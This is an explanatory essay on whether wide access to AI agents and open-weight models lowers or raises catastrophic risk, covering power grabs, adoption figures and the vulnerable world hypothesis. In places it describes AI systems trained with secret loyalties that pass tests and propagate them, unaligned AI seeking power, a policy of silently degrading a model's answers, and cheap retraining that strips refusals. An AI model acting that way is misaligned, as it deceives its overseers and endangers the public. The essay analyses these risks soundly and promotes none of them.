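# Does AI that spreads power to many people reduce or create catastrophic risk?

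## What it means for AI to spread power

AI can spread power by giving many people abilities that used to require money, training or staff. It can also concentrate power by letting a company, a government or an AI system act without needing many people to cooperate. The best-known accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe (mass death, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a lasting loss of human control) involve concentrated power. Some people see wide access, in which many people can direct capable AI at tasks they choose, as the remedy because it looks like the opposite of concentrated power. Others think wide access would cause catastrophes of its own.

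Agents have made the dispute practical. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a bank account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent runs in a loop. A language model receives the user's goal and a list of tools, then writes an action, such as a search, a click or a line of code. Ordinary software executes the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next action. The loop runs until the task is complete, an error blocks it or the user stops it.

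### One person and an agent

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots. Each is always on, has its own remote computer for browsing and can, with permission, sign in to the user's accounts (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). It can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, from email to grocery delivery (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*, 2026). One use OpenAI advertises is a side business, for which the agent helps build the website, makes a launch video and then keeps looking for customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

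Suppose a man who makes candles at home tells an AI agent to open an online shop and find buyers. He cannot program and has no employees. The agent looks through competing shops, drafts a plan, writes the code for a website and fixes errors until the pages load. It fills in the checkout form for a web address and waits for him to approve the payment. It generates product pictures and a short video. It also writes to gift shops that might stock the candles, answers their replies and puts calls in his calendar. When an order goes wrong, it refunds the customer. By the end of the month, the agent has written to strangers on his behalf, moved money between bank accounts and put a working shop on the public internet, while he has contributed a few sentences and a few approvals.

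Some people already run firms in roughly this way. Ben Broca founded a company in California in December 2025 that sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. By August 2026 it had 10,000 paying customers and no employees, according to Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026). AI answered the email, wrote and debugged the code, signed up new users and issued refunds when something broke. Claire Vo, whose planning service for product managers has more than 100,000 users, calls herself its only full-time human employee. She has nine agents, including one for sales enquiries and one for her calendar, according to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026). Agents can also manage physical projects. Inc. Russia reports on two founders in Helsinki whose agent coordinates the construction of a laboratory costing about $500,000, buying the equipment and dealing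 with the builders. The same article notes that entrepreneurs still have to check their agents' work, correct mistakes and keep setting new tasks.

The candle maker has done without a web developer, a photographer, a salesperson and an assistant. This can save a small firm a lot of money. Alex Willen, who runs about twelve online brands without staff, used to pay $2,000 to $5,000 for a product photo shoot, according to Under30CEO's *Solo Business Applications Climb as AI Fills the First Hire*. In the survey behind PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 26% of small businesses had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI, and skipping a hire was about four times as common as a layoff. But when Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August 2026, 84% of the owners who used AI reported no change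 in their workforce, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Human helpers cost money, but they can also act as a check on the people they work for. A developer can ask what a website is for and refuse to build it, and an assistant can report what they see at work. The candle maker loses nothing by working without these people, but when someone with a harmful plan does the same, there are fewer chances for somebody to stop it.

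An AI agent follows the same loop whatever its goal. With access to a brokerage account, it can read company filings, test a trading rule on past prices and place orders. In a political campaign, it can draft a message for each neighbourhood, publish the drafts, see which ones draw a response and rewrite the rest. To find security flaws, it can read a program's code, guess where a mistake lies, run a test and use the result to try again. Its user then knows of a weakness in software that other people rely on, and can report it to the maker or exploit it.

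### When one party decides

An AI system could itself end up in control if it is not aligned, meaning that it does not pursue what its designers or users intend. Such a system may work towards some other objective, and more resources, longer operation and greater freedom of action are useful for a great many objectives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that whether these things become valuable to a system depends on the system and its constraints, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. In what the paper calls permanent human disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though no one need die and humanity may even stay prosperous.

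Control could instead fall to a small group of people whose AI does exactly as they intend. In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group seizes illegitimate control by using AI in place of human helpers. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and engineers, and plotters could never be sure of getting it. Alignment doesn't protect the rest of the world here, because an AI that faithfully obeys the plotters makes them stronger. AI helps them the same way it helped the candle maker, though at a different scale, by doing work that would otherwise require people who might refuse.

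### Three layers that can concentrate or spread

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean different things. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three meanings. Development is concentrated if a handful of companies or governments make most of the leading models. Provision is concentrated if few firms run the models and offer them as a service. Control is concentrated if few people, or a single AI, determine what tasks the systems perform. The essay was a reply to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had proposed a single scale from AI progress inside one organisation to progress across many.

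One layer can spread while another concentrates, as four arrangements show. Two exist today and two are the centralised scenarios.

| Arrangement | Who develops the model | Who supplies it | Who decides its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One company | The same company | Over a billion users, within the company's rules |
| A popular model that anyone may download | One company | Many hosting firms, and anyone with the hardware | Whoever runs or rents a copy |
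| All AI under one ruler | Possibly several companies | Possibly several companies | The ruler |
| All AI merged into one agent | Possibly several companies | Possibly several companies | The AI itself |

The essay judged that development was already becoming concentrated, that provision was heading the same way, though on somewhat weaker evidence, and that control looked diffuse. It concludes that one feared form of misalignment, in which all powerful AI systems merge into one agent with one goal, requires concentrated control and not just a small number of developers. A single agent stronger than the rest of the world combined becomes less likely if very many users keep giving AI different tasks and further train models to suit their own preferences.

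That inference is sound within limits, but the third layer is ambiguous. The essay counts a world where billions of AI agents pursue their own objectives as decentralised because no one has seized all the power, even though people may not be in charge of anything there. Wide access is narrower because it requires humans to direct the AI. Even the users in the first row of the table can direct ChatGPT only as long as its supplier lets them, so their control depends on a layer that few firms hold.

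### Open-weight and closed models

How much control a maker keeps over the use of its model depends on how it releases the model. A language model consists largely of numbers, often many billions, which are adjusted during training and are called parameters or weights. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on computers belonging to the maker or its partners, and people can use the model only through the maker's service. The maker can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. It can also make the system pause for approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says that the system asks permission before taking consequential actions.

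Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall them. The leading families include DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, all from Chinese companies. Whoever runs a copy also writes the software around it, and can leave out pauses and monitoring. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few well-known models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the formal definition of open source requires.

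Makers of open-weight models attach licences to them. Some licences let users do nearly anything, while others add conditions. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement, and some models come with rules on acceptable use. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test most of these terms. Because a licence is a contract, it may deter a company with lawyers and assets but will do little to deter a criminal.

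Hardware also limits who can run a strong model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index of capability, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. Someone who wants a strong open-weight model therefore usually rents access from a hosting firm, which could in principle refuse them. But there are many such firms, and a determined user can rent or buy the machines instead.

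### How far access had spread by late 2026

OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the start of December 2026 and more than 100 million people paying for it, Mediasat reported. The weekly figure was 100 million in November 2023, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google reported a billion users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. Both companies count monthly users, so their totals are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

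Agents reach far fewer people than chatbots do. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called dots, to subscribers worldwide on its $20-a-month plan. Until then, a personal account had generally needed a plan starting at $100 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Only about one ChatGPT user in twelve pays, so most still have no dot, and OpenAI has not said whether they will get one. Free accounts did get a capable chatbot without message limits on text in August 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*).

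Estimates of AI use among businesses depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and what counts as use. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% for the period from 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to a chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) averaged six rounds of the same survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. His figures cover only businesses that have employees, so they leave out founders who work alone with AI agents.

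Other surveys find higher adoption but similarly shallow use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of small firms used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations. The owners surveyed were alumni of a business course, so the share with full integration may be even lower among typical small firms.

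The number of one-person companies is growing quickly, but many earn little. Stripe, the payments company, counted more than twice as many solo founders with over $1 million in revenue in 2025 as in 2023, International Business Times reports, though Stripe does not attribute all of the increase to AI. China has more than seven million one-person start-ups, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Бизнес берут в свои руки*; a Chinese business incubator found that more than half of such firms earn less than $1,000 a month, which makes Broca and Vo exceptions.

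The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, fell by a factor of about sixty over 45 months. Prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August 2026, and the best models are still expensive. 龙玥 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that in mid-2026 Anthropic charged from $5 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from a small model to $50 from its most expensive one. An agent that works for hours can use millions of tokens, so what a person can automate still depends partly on their budget.

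Hugging Face, the main public library for open-weight models, held more than three million of them by autumn 2026, according to ITHome's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), and 龙玥 gives Chinese models a 41% share of its downloads. But downloads are a poor measure of power. Models with fewer than a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, account for 83% of all downloads to date, if the summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) is right. Traffic is a better measure. At Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to different models, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, as Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. Vercel's customers are not the whole market, but they are building products, and they have moved to models that Mozilla estimates trail the best closed ones by only about four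 months.

### Four views

People disagree about whether spreading AI's power makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Some hold that wide access guards against takeover, because no ruler, company or AI system can easily dominate a population that has capable AI of its own. Others reply that it helps the few people who want to cause mass harm but have so far lacked the skill or the accomplices. A third worry is that millions of people will each automate something reasonable and the combined effects will harm everyone else. Some conclude that the strongest AI should stay in few hands, or that nobody should build it. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether using AI gives them power or leaves it with the supplier, whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same tools, and how much AI adds to what one malicious person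 could do anyway. They also disagree about what happens when many people's agents act at once, and whether anyone can restrict access without unacceptable drawbacks.

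## The view that wide access protects against takeover by a few

People who regard wide access as a protection argue that a ruler needs helpers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces those helpers, whoever alone holds the best AI could seize power. But if many people and institutions have AI of comparable strength, each can resist a takeover by the others.

### Costly weapons and cheap ones

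The idea is older than AI. Ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell proposed in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He considered tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions succeeded because the musket was fairly effective and almost any country could produce it. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every advance in military technique had favoured the state. Five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, but only three could in 1945. He expected the bomb to leave two or three super-states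 that would never use it on each other and whose subjects could not revolt.

Orwell thought a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it. He also thought that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

Orwell's forecast for subject peoples was badly wrong. Nuclear weapons stayed expensive and few states built them, yet most colonies in Asia and Africa won independence within three decades. More than two billion people now live in electoral democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One reason may be that a government with nuclear weapons still needed people to pay taxes, run the railways and serve in the police, and could not use the weapons to force them to.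 AI might remove that need, so it could fit Orwell's fears better than the bomb did.

AI falls partly on each side of his rule. Training a leading model, like building a battleship, is a large and expensive project. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of a new version in the billions of dollars (*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). But once an open-weight model is released, it can be copied as easily as any other file. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Californian hobbyists of the 1970s wanted small, cheap computers that would take power away from large institutions, and their movement led to the personal computer. Barak says AI is moving in the opposite direction, because more computing power, data and electricity make it more intelligent.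 He fears that concentrated power could be the default, though he thinks people and legislators can still choose otherwise.

### Helpers who could refuse

Leaders depend on both a small group of senior people and the wider public. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a head of state relies on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a challenge. Company bosses similarly rely on boards and senior managers. Ordinary people also have leverage because leaders need their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with the law. A leader with loyal AI systems could do without the coalition, and automating the economy and the armed forces could make everyone else redundant.

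Governments also have selfish reasons to treat people well. Healthy, contented citizens work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, as 80,000 Hours notes. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose these reasons, even if it still held elections. Until now, anyone running a very large organization has also had to convince many people that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million.

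History supports this premise only in part, because some coups needed very few people. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose work 80,000 Hours cites, explains coups as coordination games in which plotters win if they keep everyone else from organising against them. Officers who could intervene may fear bloodshed, may not understand what is happening until it is over, or may believe that the plotters already have support.

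Coups have sometimes been stopped even when the plotters had enough willing helpers. In mature democracies, where coups almost never happen, plotters also have to worry about the many people who could step in to stop them. An automated army is therefore more dangerous than the simple version of the argument suggests, because it would supply the plotters with soldiers and also leave fewer officers in other barracks who could decide to resist.

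It is still uncertain whether AI can replace so many people. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and a 50% chance that all labour would be fully automated by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is a reason not to rely on either date. A power grab, though, would require AI to replace only the people who could stop it by refusing to take part, such as soldiers, police officers, senior officials and the engineers who maintain the systems.

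### How a small group could seize power

The 80,000 Hours profile describes several ways a few people could use AI to take over a state. Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, had earlier worked with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a longer study of the same subject.

The most direct route to takeover by a few people is a military coup with automated forces. Developers might train military AI to obey a president or a minister instead of the law, and that official could then order it to do anything, including seize the capital. Someone could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests while working for one person. If it helped build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on until ministries and armies were full of AI that served that person. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes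 these as basic and easy to detect. A country or company with a large lead in hacking could also break into many military systems at once and either disable them or turn them on their owners.

Armies have good reasons to test such systems carefully, but rivalry between great powers could make them rush. According to the profile, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030.

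A small group might also take power without having an army at the start. AI might become good enough to speed up AI research, producing better AI that would speed up the research further. If this feedback loop (often called an intelligence explosion) began in one organisation, that organisation might end up with far more skilled AI labour than the rest of the world. It could then persuade others to hand over power, outmanoeuvre them or build weapons in secret. 80,000 Hours admits that this sounds even more like science fiction than an automated coup.

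Wealth could have a similar effect over a longer period. A country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. To do this, it would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and keep its technology from leaking. No country today produces more than a quarter of world output, so the leader would first need to make some other large gain in power.

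People might also fail to notice what was happening. In a fictional scenario in the profile, a US president of the 2030s proposes to block a merger between two AI companies, Apex and Paradox. A government council's AI systems, which all run on Apex technology, forecast economic collapse if the merger is blocked. Citizens consult their personal AI advisers, most of which are weaker versions of the two companies' own models, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The president's proposal fails. Everyone in the story has an AI adviser, and the advisers make the public easier to steer.

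### What shared access would prevent

Most of these routes depend on a gap between the plotters' AI and everyone else's, so both the profile and the study of coups describe shared access as a safeguard. Outside auditors have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty if their AI is as good as the developer's. Operators of military systems can use such AI to look for security flaws before an attacker does, though the attacker would have the same tools. An organisation would also struggle to outmanoeuvre the rest of the world if everyone else had AI nearly as good.

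Wide access offers less protection against a takeover through the military chain of command. If an army's AI obeys only the president, capable assistants on citizens' laptops will not stop it. For this danger, 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to follow the law. Wide access also does not restore the bargaining power people lose when nobody needs their work. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI available to everyone and still captures almost all the economic benefit.

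80,000 Hours also argues for more limited sharing than wide access. Its profile recommends releasing the best capabilities widely whenever this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. A legislature, a court and a few rival companies might be enough to check a president or a chief executive. The argument from power grabs therefore supports having several independent holders of strong AI, but extending access to millions of people would need a further argument.

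One argument for wide access is that a small group of trusted AI holders is easier to capture. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A president who controlled the auditors and had a majority in Congress would face few checks from either. Millions of users would be harder to control, provided they are independent of the companies that supply their AI.

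Tighter security inside AI companies slows the spread of their technology, but according to the profile, it would probably reduce the concentration of power overall, because insiders would find it harder to build secret loyalties into AI systems or misuse them. The profile also says that concentrated power could lower other risks, including reckless competition between developers and the misuse of biology, but it doesn't conclude whether the net effect on those risks would be good or bad.

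### Finding and correcting mistakes

Konwinski wants more people involved for a different reason. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If advanced AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it, but most universities cannot afford to work on systems that large. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

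The episode supports him on one point, since outsiders caught something that insiders had approved. But they did not need the model's weights to do so, and the company could undo the mistake. Aviation is similar in that investigators learn from a crash and later flights are safer. This kind of error correction works when people survive the error and can see what caused it. It offers much less protection against a mistake that nobody can reverse, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

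Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution that would give scientists from many universities and companies the computing power and models to work at the frontier. He does not ask for openness at all costs. The commons would add thousands of experts who could examine the models, without requiring a capable agent for every member of the public, so his proposal supports wide scrutiny more than wide access.

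The case for plural societies covers mistakes about values as well as faults in machines. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. When many people hold power, some will question the prevailing view, and their disagreements and experiments may lead others to reconsider. A single ruler might never reconsider, and if AI kept enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, a succession would no longer bring the usual chance for change.

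Barak applies the same reasoning to AI itself. He credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses, and he does not want to rely on an AI's good character either. In *All Watched Over* he rejects rule by a benevolent AI, as well as by a company or a government, and says no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. This reasoning applies even to an AI that seems well designed, because its design may contain mistakes that only somebody outside its control could correct.

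### Liberty, safety and commercial interest

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the best-known public case for spreading AI's power. In a February 2026 speech in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He warned that control of AI by one company or country could lead to ruin. He said that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong so that one thing does not go "mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian rule.

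This trade is reasonable if society can recover from whatever goes wrong under shared control. But Altman himself expects openly available biology models that could help people create new pathogens, and a severe enough pandemic would itself be a catastrophe. He calls for defences across society, so the trade depends on whether those defences are ready in time.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work. They say that concentrated power makes societies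 fragile, and that sharing power widely lets more people help to prepare for disruption and recover from it.

OpenAI stands to gain if governments and the public accept this argument. It sells access to its models, and News Anyway reports that it is worth nearly $1 trillion and has confidentially filed to go public. In July 2026 it signed an industry letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, but it keeps its own leading models closed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that Altman talks about putting AI in users' hands but doesn't mention a future with many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore supply billions of people and call the result decentralised while keeping the ability to cut any of them off.

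Others who make the argument also have interests in it. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, and HumanX's *Andy Konwinski* lists him as a co-founder of Laude Ventures. An open frontier would help new companies compete. But he is also spending $100 million of his own money on the cause (Heath, 2026, *The fight to keep AI research in the open*), which suggests that he believes in it. Barak discloses that he wrote his essay after a discussion with Altman, and that his views do not represent OpenAI or Harvard. His worry that the United States is falling behind on open-weight models does not obviously promote OpenAI, which sells closed models.

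This helps to explain why each person favours a particular kind of sharing, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. It is also a reason to examine the sweeping versions closely. News Anyway quotes Altman as saying that every trade of liberty for safety has been a long-term net loss for humanity. Barak makes a more careful claim that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify losses of freedom that people later regretted. Many other trades have lasted because people are glad of them. Altman and Pachocki say, for example, that traffic laws, driving licences and seatbelts made cars safe enough for everyone to use. Altman can also imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to give up some user empowerment for more resilience.

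### Releasing AI in small steps

Even if a world of evenly matched AI would be safe, we would have to reach it from one in which a few companies build the best systems. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) doubts that this will happen, because leading models need supercomputers to run, each generation needs more expensive hardware, and developers have strong incentives to keep what they build. The essay adds that distributing AI widely would worsen the risks of misuse and misalignment, and that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits.

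Its author nevertheless sketched a plan in August 2026 for how distribution might work. The developer first gives everyone a personal assistant that is clever but well short of superintelligence. It then builds a new model that is better, but by so little that it could not defeat all the previous ones combined. The developer gives everyone this model too, and repeats the process.

The small steps are meant to remove the developer's temptation to stop sharing, so in theory nobody has to trust its generosity. At each round, the developer could keep the new model for itself and try to dominate everyone else, but it would lose because the rest of the world would have models almost as good.

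The plan also requires computing power to be spread out, because small steps between models give little protection if one side owns most of it. Suppose that strength in a conflict equals model quality multiplied by computing power. A developer with 10% of the world's AI computing power would then need a model more than nine times better than its opponents' to win if they held the other 90%. A developer with half the computing power would win with any improvement. Real conflicts are more complicated, but hardware clearly matters, and Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of global AI computing capacity.

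The older models must also keep working when the conflict begins. If people reach them through the developer's own service, the developer can switch them off first. The plan therefore needs open-weight models, or suppliers that the developer does not control. And the owners of all those older models would have to act together. The rest of Ghana's army could have overpowered ten soldiers in 1981, but it did not organise in time.

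The plan still needs someone to build the AI and choose to give it away, and the author puts the odds that gradual release gets around this problem at perhaps 1 to 10%. If attacking turns out to be easier than defending, people with bad intentions could use their personal AI to do catastrophic damage, and the author doubts that smaller steps would help. One reader suggested an extra stage before each release, in which developers would look for especially destructive uses and hold the model back until countermeasures were ready. That might reduce the danger, but it would also mean that only the developer had the new model for a time before each release.

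The plan also fails if AI starts to improve itself quickly, and companies are trying to make it do so. Altman and Pachocki list an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals, alongside the personal AGI for everyone, and think AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They also want an international body that could slow development when necessary. Without something like it, the developer with the best automated researcher might make a large advance before anyone else noticed.

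The author says that keeping the steps small would require a binding agreement between countries that forbids AI from recursively improving itself, along with monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down data centres remotely if one party cheats. A pause on frontier development would need much the same measures, and the author prefers it because it is less risky. Governments might accept gradual release more easily, since they would keep receiving better AI, but it would probably be harder to enforce. Inspectors can check whether a data centre is running a large training job, but nobody has a test for whether a new model could defeat all the old ones combined.

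The author has two further reservations that would apply even if the plan worked. First, personal AI protects only those who have it, and factory-farmed chickens, for example, will not. Second, a balance of power might not be peaceful. Many superintelligent agents with different goals might go to war, take revenge, or try to force concessions from one another by threatening to cause terrible suffering, and some might carry out those threats.

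## The view that wide access arms the few who want mass harm

Orwell thought that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, the world might have fallen back into barbarism. People who oppose wide access fear something similar from AI. Most people may need AI nearly as good as the strongest party's to prevent a takeover, but preventing mass killing may require that none of them can use it to kill on a huge scale.

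### If nuclear bombs were easy to make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

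Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one.

In Bostrom's imagined history, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea further. If the US government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder why, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it for themselves. The government can ban the production of glass, which the bomb requires, but old glass will remain available for years. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and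 people who just want to see what happens to destroy many cities. In the better of his two endings, police raid homes and execute people on the spot for having banned materials. In the worse one, factions fight with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

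- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when they touch vital national security interests.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are substantially self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

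He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger, but the one that matters for wide access is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it needs to be to qualify, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, terrorists would become more dangerous, but Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could instead make a germ in that year that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

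Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Dangerous knowledge from an obedient AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the underlying danger of a superintelligence is the power it would confer, whoever ends up using it. Much of the debate about catastrophe is about whether such a system would escape human control, but one that did exactly what its users asked would still be dangerous if one of them belonged to a doomsday cult.

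Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of the world can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up discovery of every kind. Those discoveries might include what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity or kill most of it.

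Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to fail. He argues that understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about which truths an AI should withhold, and that armies and many open-source developers will not accept a model that withholds information from them. He adds that safeguards are cheap to remove, citing a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. How much this help would add to what that person could do without it is a separate question.

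Nielsen thinks alignment work makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities closer, while doing little about what happens when less scrupulous groups build the same thing. In *Which Future?* (2026) he compares an aligned AI to a "safe" match. Societies controlled fire by changing building materials, installing alarms and writing fire codes, rather than by changing matches. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

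The comparison also gives some support to wide access, because nearly everyone can buy matches and cities still stand. But most fires start small, and people had centuries to learn from them. Nielsen worries that AI could produce new threats faster than institutions can respond.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen accepts that open-source AI may redistribute power in healthy ways in the short term. But he thinks the long-term problem is that humans will have too much power, and that making it more widely available will make things worse. He does not want AI companies to hold all of that power either, so he urges researchers to build up defences and institutions outside the companies. He admits that he knows of no full solution.

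### A simple model of the risk

The argument so far says that a large enough population will contain someone willing and able to cause a catastrophe. A simple model shows what this depends on:

expected successful attacks = users × share willing × share of those who are able × share not stopped

Suppose a billion people have access to the AI, and one in ten million of them, or 100 people, would use it for mass killing. If one in a hundred of those is able to do it and nothing stops them, the expected number of successful attacks is 1. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Defences that stop 99% of attempts reduce the expected number to 0.01 and the chance to about 1%.

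These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each factor turns on a different factual question.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Question that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | Can anyone restrict access, and at what cost? |
| Share willing | 1 in 10 million | How many people want mass harm enough to attempt it? |
| Share of the willing who are able | 1 in 100 | How much does AI add to what one malicious person can do? |
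| Share not stopped | All, or 1 in 100 with strong defences | Do attackers or defenders gain more from shared tools? |

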